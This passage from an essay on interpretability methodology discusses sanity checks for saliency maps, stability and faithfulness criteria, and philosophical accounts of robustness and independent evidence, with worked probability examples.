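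When one sensor is removed at a time, the scores with zero infidelity are (0.01, 0) at the first point and (0, 0.01) at the second. These scores differ by about 0.014, exactly as much as the inputs do, so the ratio is 1. The same function therefore has two exact explanations at the same two points, one very unstable and one quite stable. The unstable one measures the effect of a slight change in a reading, and the stable one measures the effect of losing a sensor. The stable one is easy to misread, because its tiny scores could suggest that neither sensor matters, when each is a backup for the other.

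Yeh and colleagues also tested whether explanations with low infidelity help people. They made images with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one model to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people saw explanations and said which half the model used. They were right 88 per cent of the time with explanations that minimised infidelity, and 47 to 53 per cent of the time with the other three methods, which is close to chance. The infidelity measure in this study considered two changes, blanking out the left half or the right half, so it closely matched the question people were asked. The result supports infidelity as a measure when the researcher already knows which changes matter, but most people who use heat maps don't know this.

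### The parameter-randomisation test

Infidelity is based on changes to the input, but Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, changed the model. They took trained image classifiers, replaced learned weights with random ones, and compared each method's heat maps before and after. In the cascading version of the test, they randomised the layers in turn, from the output layer down, until no learned weights remained. In the other version, they randomised only one layer. The largest model was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and the others were small networks trained on digits or pictures of clothing.

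The plain gradient and GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, both changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass, barely changed no matter how much of the network was randomised. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also barely changed.

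After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input, and the absolute scores still had a high rank correlation with the original scores. But the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so the input image remains visible even when the gradient is random.

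Stability is a fault in this test because the weights, which contain what the network learned, have all been replaced. For the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights have to produce a new explanation. A heat map that stays the same after this change must come from the image or the network's architecture. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model, and the two look strikingly similar. Edges often coincide with the object that a person expects the model to use, so the maps look convincing even though they don't help anyone debug the model.

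In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. If shuffling the diagnoses attached to a set of CT scans leaves the explanations unchanged, those explanations do not depend on the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

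None of this contradicts the requirement of stability under small changes. Stability requires d(E(m, M, x), E(m, M′, x)) to be small when M′ is close to M, and the randomisation test requires it to be large when M′ is far from M, so a good method could satisfy both.

### Criticisms and revisions of the test

Few critics dispute that an explanation should depend on the weights, but several have found that methods can fail the randomisation test for other reasons. One is that the comparison ignores the sign of the scores. Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that integrated gradients passes if the sign is kept, as Binder, Weber and colleagues recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Yeh and colleagues' results are consistent with this. After they randomised the last layer of a ResNet-50, the correlation between old and new integrated-gradients maps was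 0.18 with signs and 0.61 without.

The result of a sanity check also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a correct map had to highlight only that object. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, and Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason to prefer one over the other based on this kind of test. In an ordinary photograph with one main object, maps from a trained and a random network might look alike because both centre on that object.

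Binder and colleagues found a more basic problem in how the test measures change. One of the usual similarity measures, SSIM, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_AB is the covariance between patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a constant. If the maps are independent noise, σ_AB is zero and the factor is close to its minimum. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore get an excellent score, as if it depended heavily on the weights. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they did so well. When Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet images and measured how far the model's output fell, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients. This check has its own weakness, because blurred patches make images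 unlike any the model was trained on.

Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising a network's layers from the top down leaves much of its behaviour intact. If the untouched lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no set of random layers above them can make the output respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain important. If two groups have the same number of activations but one is at least ten times stronger, their theorem gives the weaker group at most about a 3 per cent chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one under random weights. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer can leave the output scores strongly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful explanation should stay largely the same. This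 argument applies the faithfulness-first principle, that an explanation should change only as much as the model has, to the principle's own best-known test. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a method depends on the weights at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test in two ways. Smooth MPRT (MPRT is short for model parameter randomisation test) averages each map over about 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, so that noise no longer counts as sensitivity to the weights. Gradient-based methods lost the most from this. Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps and computes

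(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e),

where e is the original explanation, ê is the explanation of the fully randomised model, and ξ is the entropy of the scores, a measure of how disordered they are. A faithful explanation should become more disordered when the model does. On this version guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, reversing the 2018 order.

The revisions improve the test modestly. On a scale of metric reliability where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 in different settings, and Efficient MPRT scored between 0.55 and 0.74. In some settings, Efficient MPRT ranked random scores above GradCAM, though by small margins. Every method tested changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so all pass the yes-or-no version of the test that Binder and colleagues recommend.

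Researchers still use the test, and the old difficulties recur. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and scores the change as one minus the absolute correlation between maps, which would again give pure noise a high score. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests an image classifier with a built-in heat map. After full randomisation, it reports an overlap of only 0.109 between the top tenth of patches in the new and original maps, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet the cosine similarity between the maps was 0.963, which on its own would suggest a clear failure. Cosine similarity is misleading for maps whose scores are all positive and fairly even. For example, (1.0, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.0) rank the two features in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

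*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for a given task. It also repeats the 2018 conclusion that guided backpropagation fails them. Later work casts much more doubt on that conclusion than on the principle behind the checks.

### The reply from those who require stability

Some researchers still argue that explanations should be stable. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) require stability under small input noise, redundant features, minor retraining and gradual shifts in the data. Their index is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the explanation. They present it as a complement to faithfulness tests, and the fire alarm shows why those tests are needed too. If noise changed which sensor had the higher reading in half of all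 trials, the gradient would be exact every time but have a Δ of about 0.71 and an index of 0.59, while a constant explanation would score 1.

A better reply is that an explanation may change when the model's computation changes, but a changed explanation needs a reason when the output and the internal processing both stay the same. Agarwal and colleagues' measures of relative representation stability and relative output stability follow this idea.

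The reply clearly applies to LIME's resampling, because if two runs on the same input to the same model give different scores, nothing in the model can account for the difference. It also applies to explanations that change between two inputs even though the model responds to every relevant change in the same way at both inputs.

It does not cover the max example. The output is the same at both points, but it depends on a different sensor at each, so the processing differs. In the one-ReLU version, the ReLU is on at (1.00, 0.99), with a value of 0.01, and off at (0.99, 1.00). Comparing only outputs would not reveal this difference. *From Movements to Metrics* (2024), which evaluates explanations of a network that recognises human activities, compares only inputs with equal outputs. The two alarm readings meet that condition, so the exact gradient would count as unstable. Under relative representation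 stability it might not, depending on how distance is measured, because the ReLU's value falls by only 0.01 in absolute terms but by 100 per cent in relative terms.

The gradient of a ReLU network's raw output depends only on the weights and on which units are on. If the gradient differs between two inputs, at least one unit must have switched, so the change always has some cause in the model. This applies even to attacks that give a picture of a dog the gradient map of a cat. The manipulated map is a correct gradient, though it can fairly be criticised for describing the model over a neighbourhood too small to be of interest.

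That complaint also has some force against the alarm. Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.10 at the first point and 0.09 at the second, so the two points are nearly alike for changes of that size, and the jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1) greatly exaggerates the difference. Whether the max example calls for a stable explanation therefore depends on the size of change the user cares about, and it doesn't call for one when those changes are well below 0.01.

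*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives a direct way to look for the missing reason. When two models' explanations name different top features, it checks whether each model is more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. The same check works for two inputs to one model. The alarm is more sensitive to x₁ near (1.00, 0.99) than near (0.99, 1.00), and the reverse holds for x₂, so the change in the gradient passes the check. Two LIME runs that name different top features for the same input would fail, because the model's sensitivities are identical in both runs.

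## The view that agreement between methods is evidence of truth

The two views described so far apply to one method at a time. A third view, much older than interpretability research, is that we should believe a finding when several different methods lead to it. Nederbragt (2003) requires the methods to be independent and to rest on different background knowledge.

Comparing independent methods is most attractive where nobody can look up the right answer. Harry Collins pointed out in 1985 that scientists trust data because a reliable instrument produced them, but judge the instrument reliable because it produces the right data. Interpretability has the same problem because nobody can observe faithfulness directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology*, the philosopher Sylvia Culp proposed a solution in 1995. She argued that if independent methods produce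 the same data, their agreement supports both the data and the instruments.

### Independent lies and real objects

Richard Levins built mathematical models of animal and plant populations. Every such model simplifies, so a modeller can't easily tell whether a result comes from the biology or from a simplifying assumption. In 1966 Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all lead to a similar result, it probably does not depend on the details of any one of them. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". One of his robust results concerned niche breadth, roughly the range of conditions a species can live in. Changes over time, patchy surroundings, habitat productivity and the way a species hunts could all affect niche breadth similarly, because each contributed to the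 uncertainty of the environment.

Levins wrote about what follows from theoretical assumptions, which Woodward calls derivational robustness. William Wimsatt, who learned the idea from Levins, extended it to experiments, measurements and perception in a 1981 paper that Soler and colleagues reprint. In his procedure, a researcher takes several independent ways of detecting or deriving something and looks for what stays the same across them. The researcher then works out the conditions under which it stays the same and explains any cases where it does not.

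For Wimsatt, all robustness checks serve to separate the real from the illusory. We believe a table is real because the edges we see roughly coincide with the edges we feel, and few illusions could deceive both senses in the same way. A dream can involve several senses, but it isn't consistent over time or between people. He thinks the same reasoning explains why seventeenth-century philosophers held that shape and size belong to objects, while colour and taste are partly in us. We can detect shape by sight and touch, but colour only by sight. Wimsatt presents robustness as a heuristic that usually works but can fail.

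Ian Hacking applied the idea to microscopes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, his question "Do we see through a microscope?" was really about how to distinguish a valid result from an artefact of the apparatus. Part of his answer, which Stegenga summarises in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009), is that we have more reason to believe in a structure inside a cell if different types of microscope show it. A light microscope uses visible light and an electron microscope uses electrons, so a defect of one is unlikely to reappear in the other. Interpreting the two images also requires different theories, so a single theoretical mistake is unlikely to explain both.

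The most famous case is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, about 6.022 × 10²³. Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin cited thirteen independent ways to determine it. One used Brownian motion, the jittering of small grains suspended in a liquid. Other methods that philosophers cite include radioactive decay, electrochemistry and the scattering of X-rays by crystals. An error in tracking grains has little to do with an error in electrochemistry, so the two methods would be very unlikely to give the same wrong value. Wesley Salmon argued in 1984 that the agreement has a common cause, the existence of molecules.

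### The probability that every method misleads

Wimsatt puts a number on the coincidence, using the engineering theory of reliability. Suppose each of n methods has a probability p of misleading us, in the sense of supporting a claim that is in fact false. Suppose also that the failures are independent, so one method's misleading us does not change the probability that another does. The first method misleads with probability p. If it has misled us, the second still misleads with probability p, so both do with probability p × p. Every further method multiplies the result by p again, which gives

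P(all n methods mislead) = pⁿ.

With p = 0.1 and n = 3, this is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand.

Wimsatt contrasts agreement between independent methods with a chain of reasoning in which every step has to be right. If each of n steps fails independently with probability p, the chain succeeds with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A chain of three steps that each fail one time in ten fails 27.1 per cent of the time. If any one of the three were enough, the argument would fail only 0.1 per cent of the time. A theory that derives everything from a few axioms therefore has a hidden weakness, because it needs longer chains and offers fewer alternative routes to each conclusion. Many interpretability findings depend on such chains. For example, a researcher trains an SAE, selects an entry from its dictionary and asks a language model to name it, and a mistake at any step can spoil the conclusion.

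Agreement on a specific value is stronger evidence than agreement on a yes or no. Suppose a misleading method is equally likely to return any of ten wrong values. Three misleading methods then all return the same value with probability (1/10)² = 0.01, so the probability that all three mislead and also agree falls from 0.001 to 0.00001. This helps explain why Perrin's case persuaded people. It also makes the agreement between the five sentiment directions that Tigges and colleagues found stronger evidence than five reports that some sentiment direction exists, because directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions can differ in many ways.

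All these figures assume that the methods fail independently. If three methods learn from the same flawed dataset, they may all fail whenever one does, and the probability of joint failure stays close to 0.1. Wimsatt illustrates the danger with a case from evolutionary biology. Almost all of twelve models agreed that natural selection between groups rarely matters, but they shared several unrealistic assumptions that favoured this conclusion.

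### Why joint failure is not the probability of error

The figure of one in a thousand is easy to misread as the probability that the claim is false. It is the probability that all three methods would support the claim if it were false. The probability that the claim is false, given that all three support it, also depends on how probable the claim was beforehand. If π is that prior probability and s is the probability that a method supports a claim that is true, Bayes' theorem gives

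P(false, given n supporting methods) = (1 − π)pⁿ / [(1 − π)pⁿ + πsⁿ].

For p = 0.1 and s = 0.9, the results are:

| Prior probability that the claim is true | Probability it is false after one method supports it | Probability it is false after three methods support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 10% | 0.14% |
| 1 in 100 | 92% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 58% |

The bottom row corresponds to 100 true claims among 100,000 candidates. Three methods will all support about 73 of the true claims and about 100 of the false ones. A researcher may be in roughly this position when searching a dictionary of many thousands of directions for one that represents a particular concept. Testing a single hypothesis with good theoretical support is closer to the top row.

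Stegenga describes robustness as a "no-miracles" argument: it would be a miracle if several independent experiments all showed something that was not real. He mentions the suspicion that such arguments commit the base-rate fallacy, which means ignoring the prior, but does not take a side. The table shows that the suspicion is justified if someone infers near-certainty from agreement alone. Agreement is still evidence, because in every row three supporting methods multiply the odds in favour of the claim by (0.9/0.1)³, or 729.

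### Agreement as insurance and as a control

Nobody knows the value of p for a probe or a patching experiment, so an account of agreement that does not need one would be useful. *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims* (Staley, 2004) distinguishes the strength of some evidence from the security of the claim that it is evidence at all. A thermometer reading of 39 °C is strong evidence of fever if the thermometer works, but the claim that it is strong evidence is only as secure as that assumption. Suppose a thermometer of a different design also reads 39 °C. The second reading makes it more likely that the first thermometer works, which Staley calls second-order evidence. It is also evidence of fever even if the first thermometer turns out to be broken, which Staley calls back-up evidence.

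A researcher who trains a probe to separate positive from negative film reviews assumes that the two groups do not also differ in something irrelevant, such as length. If patching between prompts of equal length points to the same layer, she still has some reason to think that the layer carries sentiment, even if she later discovers that the positive reviews were longer. Retraining the probe with new random seeds would not protect her conclusion against that discovery.

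*Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena* (Kuorikoski and Marchionni, 2016) treats triangulation as causal reasoning from data to a phenomenon. A result might come from the phenomenon or from a peculiarity of the procedure that generated the data. A second procedure without that peculiarity acts as a control. If the result persists, the peculiarity probably did not cause it. If the result disappears, the apparent phenomenon may be an artefact of one method.

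On this view, the number of methods that agree matters less than which errors each one can rule out. Gradient × input and integrated gradients share a known flaw. Both multiply by the input, so they can show its outline whatever the network has learned. When they agree on an outline, that can't show that it comes from the model. A method that doesn't multiply by the input would be a better check, even if it were less accurate in general.

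### The bacterial mesosome

Electron microscopists first saw the mesosome, a bag-shaped membrane inside certain bacteria, in 1953. From about 1960 to 1983, biologists generally took it to be a real part of the cell and proposed roles for it in cell division and respiration. They now regard it as an artefact of sample preparation.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only electron microscopes could show mesosomes, because the bacteria were too small for light microscopy. That ruled out the comparison Hacking recommends. An electron microscope needs a vacuum, so the cells required a lot of preparation. Microscopists fixed them with chemicals, mostly osmium tetroxide, and added substances such as glycol to prevent damage from freezing water. Some then embedded the cells and cut them into very thin slices, while others froze them rapidly and fractured them along their membranes.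 At first, mesosomes appeared under a variety of conditions, but later more and more studies failed to find them, and experiments showed that the chemical fixatives directly damaged bacterial membranes.

Philosophers disagree about whether robustness reasoning settled the matter. *Defending Robustness* (Culp, 1994) recounts Nicolas Rasmussen's 1993 argument that robustness fails when tested against this episode. Microscopists spent fifteen years treating images from various preparation techniques as evidence for a structure they eventually rejected. Rasmussen also denied that microscopists used robustness to decide between conflicting observations.

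Culp replies that a fuller reading of the research literature supports the opposite conclusion. She argues that the more robust body of data ultimately did not support the mesosome's existence, and that microscopists reasonably relied on robustness when they judged the mesosome an artefact. This defence requires a way to compare the robustness of two bodies of data, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody has produced one.

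Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, rejects Culp's account and attributes the outcome to what he calls reliable process reasoning, in which scientists trust data to the extent that they have reason to think the process behind them is reliable. Microscopists trusted electron micrographs of fixed cells until they learned what fixation did to membranes. Marcel Weber (2005) similarly thinks that the microscopists established a causal relationship between fixation and the appearance of mesosomes, and needed no special kind of reasoning to do it.

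Hudson and Weber explain the final verdict better, because the fixation experiments showed why the earlier images had been misleading, which a count of techniques for and against could not have done. But their explanation leaves a role for comparing methods. Cutting a cell instead of fracturing it does not remove damage that a fixative has already done, so these two techniques could give the same false result. Comparing fixed with unfixed cells could expose the error, and on Kuorikoski and Marchionni's account, this is the sort of comparison to make.

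Biologists also had evidence from trying to isolate the structures. They can recover mitochondria from broken cells with a centrifuge and measure the activity of their enzymes, but they never managed to isolate mesosomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this physical robustness and says that philosophers have largely neglected it, though isolated structures can be artefacts too. The difference between mitochondria and mesosomes resembles the difference between a network feature that an experimenter can also manipulate and one that several methods only detect.

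### When methods disagree

The best-known examples of robustness are mostly cases where methods agreed. Stegenga argues that these examples are unrepresentative, because historians tend to write about scientific successes, and evidence that looks consistent in retrospect was often messy at the time. He claims that when several methods are available, their results usually conflict, and an argument from agreement then gives no guidance.

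He describes two ways evidence can be discordant. Results are inconsistent if one method supports a claim and another supports its negation. They are incongruent if they are about such different things that comparing them requires further assumptions, as when a test on mice measures one quantity and a clinical trial measures another. Interpretability has both problems. The five sentiment procedures produced inconsistent results on whether swapping the direction reverses most real reviews, and a heat map and a probe's accuracy are incongruent.

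Stegenga's main example is influenza. When he wrote, clinicians tended to believe that it spreads by contact, through large droplets and contaminated surfaces. Outbreaks almost never spread over long distances, and nurses and doctors seldom caught the disease unless they had given close care. Some virologists and occupational health experts believed that it could also travel through the air. Their evidence was a case in which one passenger infected many others on a grounded aeroplane, experiments in which prisoners breathed the virus through filters, and mathematical models of sneezes. The question mattered in practice because contact transmission called for cheap surgical masks and airborne transmission for expensive fitted ones. British guidelines from 2007 appealed to the "balance of evidence" without explaining how to balance it. Stegenga thinks there is no agreed method for doing so.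 Scientists can remove the conflict by deciding that some of the evidence is irrelevant, but they lack general criteria for relevance too.

Stegenga still accepts that evidence from several techniques often supports a hypothesis better than evidence from one, at least when the techniques agree, and he finds Perrin's argument convincing. His objection is that there are limits to how often researchers can use this strategy and how precisely they can state how much support it gives.

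One reply to Stegenga is that methods agree more often than he suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he does not discuss DNA sequencing, the example on which Culp based her 1995 argument. Different sequencing techniques rely on different biochemical processes and theoretical assumptions, and their results often agree. Neither DNA sequencing nor Stegenga's influenza example can establish how common discordance is in general.

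Allan Franklin replies that scientists can resolve a conflict by collecting more data with additional independent techniques. Stegenga answers that the variety of techniques caused the conflict in the first place. This objection is fair if researchers only add another result, but less so if they choose the new technique to find out why the old ones disagree.

Wimsatt's paper, which predates the objection by almost thirty years, supports this more selective use of new evidence. Drawing on the psychologist Donald Campbell, Wimsatt argues that disagreement can be very productive. If two instruments measure the same thing and give different answers, at least one of the differences must come from how the instruments interact with it. Investigating the mismatch can reveal their biases and lead to a better estimate, or show that they were not measuring the same thing. How much researchers learn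 depends on how much they already know about the instruments, which is a serious limitation for a method as new as the sparse autoencoder, whose typical errors are still poorly understood.

The probability calculation shows that a rule for combining discordant evidence would need the values of p and s for each method. With p = 0.1 and s = 0.9, a supporting method multiplies the odds of a claim by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a method that fails to support it multiplies them by 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. Two supporting methods and one dissenting method therefore multiply the odds by 9 × 9 × 1/9 = 9, the same as a single supporting method. If the dissenting method is better than the others, with p = 0.01 and s = 0.99, it multiplies the odds by 0.01/0.99 = 1/99, and the combined factor is 81/99, or about 0.82. The claim is then slightly less probable than before, although two of the three methods support it.

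Bayes' theorem gives a rule for combining results from independent methods whose error rates are known. Stegenga's objection still applies in practice, because researchers rarely know those rates and may disagree about what each result implies for the claim. They could instead take a majority vote among a heat map, a probe and a patching experiment, but they would then be assuming that all three are equally reliable.

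## The view that agreement counts only if errors are independent

Agreement is strong evidence only if the methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. Wimsatt's formula assumes that they fail independently. Philosophers disagree about what kind of independence agreement requires and whether theoretical models can ever have it.

### Orzack and Sober's objection to Levins

In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised Levins's idea that truth is the intersection of independent lies. They argued that Levins's models can't be independent because they share a biological assumption, as Schupbach (2018) recounts in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. The models aren't logically independent either. If one assumes that animals mate at random and another assumes that like mates with like, they can't both be true.

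Their other objection concerns evidence. Suppose E is everything biologists have observed about some species, and R is a result derived from a model. A modeller who derives R again from a second model learns something about the models but nothing new about the species. As Lehtinen puts it, P(E | R) is unchanged, so the observations support R exactly as much as they did before.

Biologists usually know that every one of their models is false in some respect, so a result that follows from all of them could still be false. If they knew that one of the models was true, the result would have to be true as well.

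The complaint about a shared assumption relies on too strict a standard of independence. Two accurate thermometers in the same room are not independent in the everyday sense, because one reading predicts the other well. But they agree because both respond to the temperature, which is no reason to distrust them. The objection about evidence is more serious, and it came up again in the recent debate.

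### Kinds of independence

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, ask what independence means for empirical evidence rather than for theoretical models. They find that philosophers have treated two ideas as one.

*Ontic independence* means that the methods rely on different materials, assumptions or theories. Hacking had this in mind when he described different kinds of microscope as "essentially unrelated chunks of physics". *Conditional probabilistic independence* concerns how often results occur together. For results e₁ and e₂ and a hypothesis H, it requires that each result supports H on its own and that

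P(e₁ and e₂ | H is true) = P(e₁ | H is true) × P(e₂ | H is true), and

P(e₁ and e₂ | H is false) = P(e₁ | H is false) × P(e₂ | H is false).

Once we know whether H is true, we can learn nothing more about one result from the other. When these conditions hold, the two results together always support H more than either does alone. Each result multiplies the odds of H by its likelihood ratio, P(e | H is true) / P(e | H is false).

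Methods can't be ontically independent if they all pass through what Stegenga and Menon call an inferential bottleneck. Their best example is the 1944 experiment by Avery, MacLeod and McCarty on the substance that turns harmless pneumonia bacteria into dangerous ones. Six kinds of test suggested that the substance was DNA. Some measured its chemical composition, ultraviolet absorption and molecular weight, and another showed that an enzyme that breaks down DNA inactivated it. But all six used samples from the same purification process. Critics pointed out that the samples could contain up to 5 per cent protein without the available tests detecting it, and that this protein might be what changed the bacteria. The conclusion turned out to be right, but because the tests shared this weakness, they supported it much less than six independent tests would have.

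Stegenga and Menon explain the mesosome case in the same way, saying that the apparently varied observations shared a technique for preparing samples. They also report that one early researcher, Fitz-James, claimed to have seen mesosomes with light microscopes and in living bacteria. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Stanford Encyclopedia's statement that only electron microscopes could show them. A shared preparation technique also would not obviously explain a sighting in living bacteria.

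A shared assumption weakens the evidence from agreement only to the extent that the assumption might be wrong. All optical instruments depend on wave optics, for example, but physicists are so sure of wave optics that an error in it is not a realistic explanation for a false agreement between instruments.

### Different methods whose results are not independent

Stegenga and Menon's main argument is that ontic independence is not enough even when there is no bottleneck. A detective has a list of murder suspects, half of them from La Jolla in California. At the scene she finds a blond hair and some type A blood, both of which must be the murderer's. The suspects have these characteristics:

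| | Suspects from La Jolla | Suspects from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 60% | 40% |
| Type A blood | 60% | 40% |
| Both | 20% | 40% |

The hair alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50 to 60 per cent, and so does the blood alone. If the two traits were independent within each group, both together would raise it to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69 per cent. But only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40 per cent of the other suspects, so the probability falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 33 per cent. The two results together therefore count against the hypothesis, even though each supports it alone and the two tests share no questionable assumption.

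Someone could object that hair and blood are not independent here, because the two traits are linked among these suspects. Stegenga and Menon answer that this changes the meaning of ontic independence. Philosophers normally judge it by comparing the methods, while the objection judges it by how the results are distributed given a particular hypothesis, as the probabilistic definition already does. Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived and don't claim that such cases are common in science. But the example shows that a list of differences between two methods can't guarantee that their agreement has any value as evidence.

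They also acknowledge that probabilistic independence ensures that a second result adds some support, but not that the support is strong enough to justify belief. In practice, a researcher rarely knows whether the two equations hold.

### What a shared source of error costs

A small calculation shows how much depends on the second equation. Suppose that a claim has a prior probability of 0.5 and that each of two methods supports it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. After one method supports the claim, its probability is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90. If the methods are conditionally independent, then after both support it the probability is

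0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81 / 0.82 = 0.988.

Two methods' results can be conditionally independent and still strongly correlated, as in the thermometer case. Before anyone runs the first method, the second has a 0.5 probability of supporting the claim. After the first has supported it, that probability rises to 0.82, because the claim is now probably true.

Now suppose that 0.08 of each method's 0.1 probability of false support comes from one source that misleads both, such as a flawed set of film reviews on which a researcher trained both methods. Results on true claims remain independent. If the claim is false, the shared source misleads both methods with probability 0.08. With probability 0.92 it does not act, and each method must then go wrong by itself. The probability q of doing so has to satisfy 0.08 + 0.92q = 0.1, so q is about 0.022. The probability that both methods support a false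 claim is therefore

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022² ≈ 0.0804,

about eight times the figure for independent methods. The claim's probability after both methods support it is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.0804), or 0.910. The second method has raised it by only one percentage point, from 0.90 to 0.91.

The same calculation for other amounts of shared error gives:

| Part of the 0.1 that is shared | Probability that both support a false claim | Probability of the claim after both support it |
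|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.988 |
| 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.978 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.939 |
| 0.08 | 0.080 | 0.910 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.890 |

Sharing even a tenth of the error nearly doubles the chance that the claim is false after two supporting results, from 1.2 to 2.2 per cent. In the bottom row, the claim is slightly less probable after two supporting results than after one, because the second method is certain to support any false claim that the first supported but might miss a true one.

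Adding more methods with the same weakness makes this worse. If a third method shares the 0.08 source of error with the other two and also supports the claim, the probability that the claim is true drops from 0.910 to 0.901. With ten such methods, it is 0.81. Real methods probably also tend to miss the same true claims, which would weaken the effect. Still, unanimous support from many similar methods can be a sign that something is wrong with all of them.

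A less accurate method with different weaknesses can be more useful. Suppose the second method supports true claims with probability 0.7 and false ones with probability 0.3, but shares no source of error with the first. If both methods support the claim, its probability is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03), or 0.955, compared with 0.910 for two accurate methods that share most of their errors.

### Schupbach's alternative

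Schupbach thinks that probabilistic independence is the wrong requirement, because some of the best examples of robustness do not meet it. His main case is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of *Clarkia pulchella* moving in water. He first suspected that their unusual shape caused the movement, but pollen from other plants moved as well. Other materials also moved, including powdered minerals and a fragment of the Sphinx, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. Perrin concluded that the movement must come from the liquid, as Einstein's molecular explanation of 1905 implied.

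The experiments were far from independent. Brown suspended both the pollen and the powdered rock in water under similar conditions. If we learned that the pollen experiment had misled us because evaporation was stirring the water, we would distrust the rock experiment too. The experiments therefore lack *reliability independence*, the condition that a misleading result from one method does not make a misleading result from another more likely.

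The experiments also do not satisfy the second of Stegenga and Menon's equations. If the molecular hypothesis is false and the motion comes from something in the particles, seeing one kind of pollen move makes it more likely that other kinds will. Schupbach adds that requiring only partial independence doesn't help. The experiments do not come close to independence, and there is no clear reason to think that less closely related experiments would have served Perrin better.

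What mattered, according to Schupbach, was that each new experiment could eliminate an explanation that the earlier ones had left standing. Let E be the past results, H the hypothesis a researcher wants to support, and H′ a rival that also explains E. A new method is useful if H strongly predicts that it will give the same result again and H′ strongly predicts that it will not:

P(same result | H and E) ≈ 1, and P(same result | H′ and E) ≈ 0.

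If the result appears, H′ is effectively eliminated. H and H′ can compete without contradicting each other if accepting one leaves nothing in E for the other to explain.

Suppose that after the pollen experiments the molecular hypothesis has a probability of 0.5, the vital force hypothesis 0.3, and all other explanations together 0.2. The molecular hypothesis predicts that powdered rock will move too, and the vital force hypothesis predicts that it will not. Suppose, cautiously, that all the other explanations also predict movement. When the rock moves, the vital force hypothesis is ruled out and the probability of the molecular hypothesis rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or 0.71. If the vital force hypothesis had started at only 0.02, with the other explanations at 0.48, the same observation would have raised the molecular hypothesis only to 0.51. Schupbach shows in general that the gain depends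 on how plausible the eliminated rival was and how well it fitted the earlier evidence.

His account also suggests addressing the shared source of error by using a second method that it does not mislead, even if the two methods share other errors. After one method has supported the claim, the probability that the claim is true is 0.90, the probability that the shared source misled the method is 0.08, and the probability of some other error is 0.02. Suppose a second method never supports the claim when the shared source misled the first, but repeats all of the first method's other mistakes. If the second method supports true claims with probability 0.9, then after both methods support the claim its probability is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.02), or 0.976, which is almost as high as it would be if the methods were fully independent.

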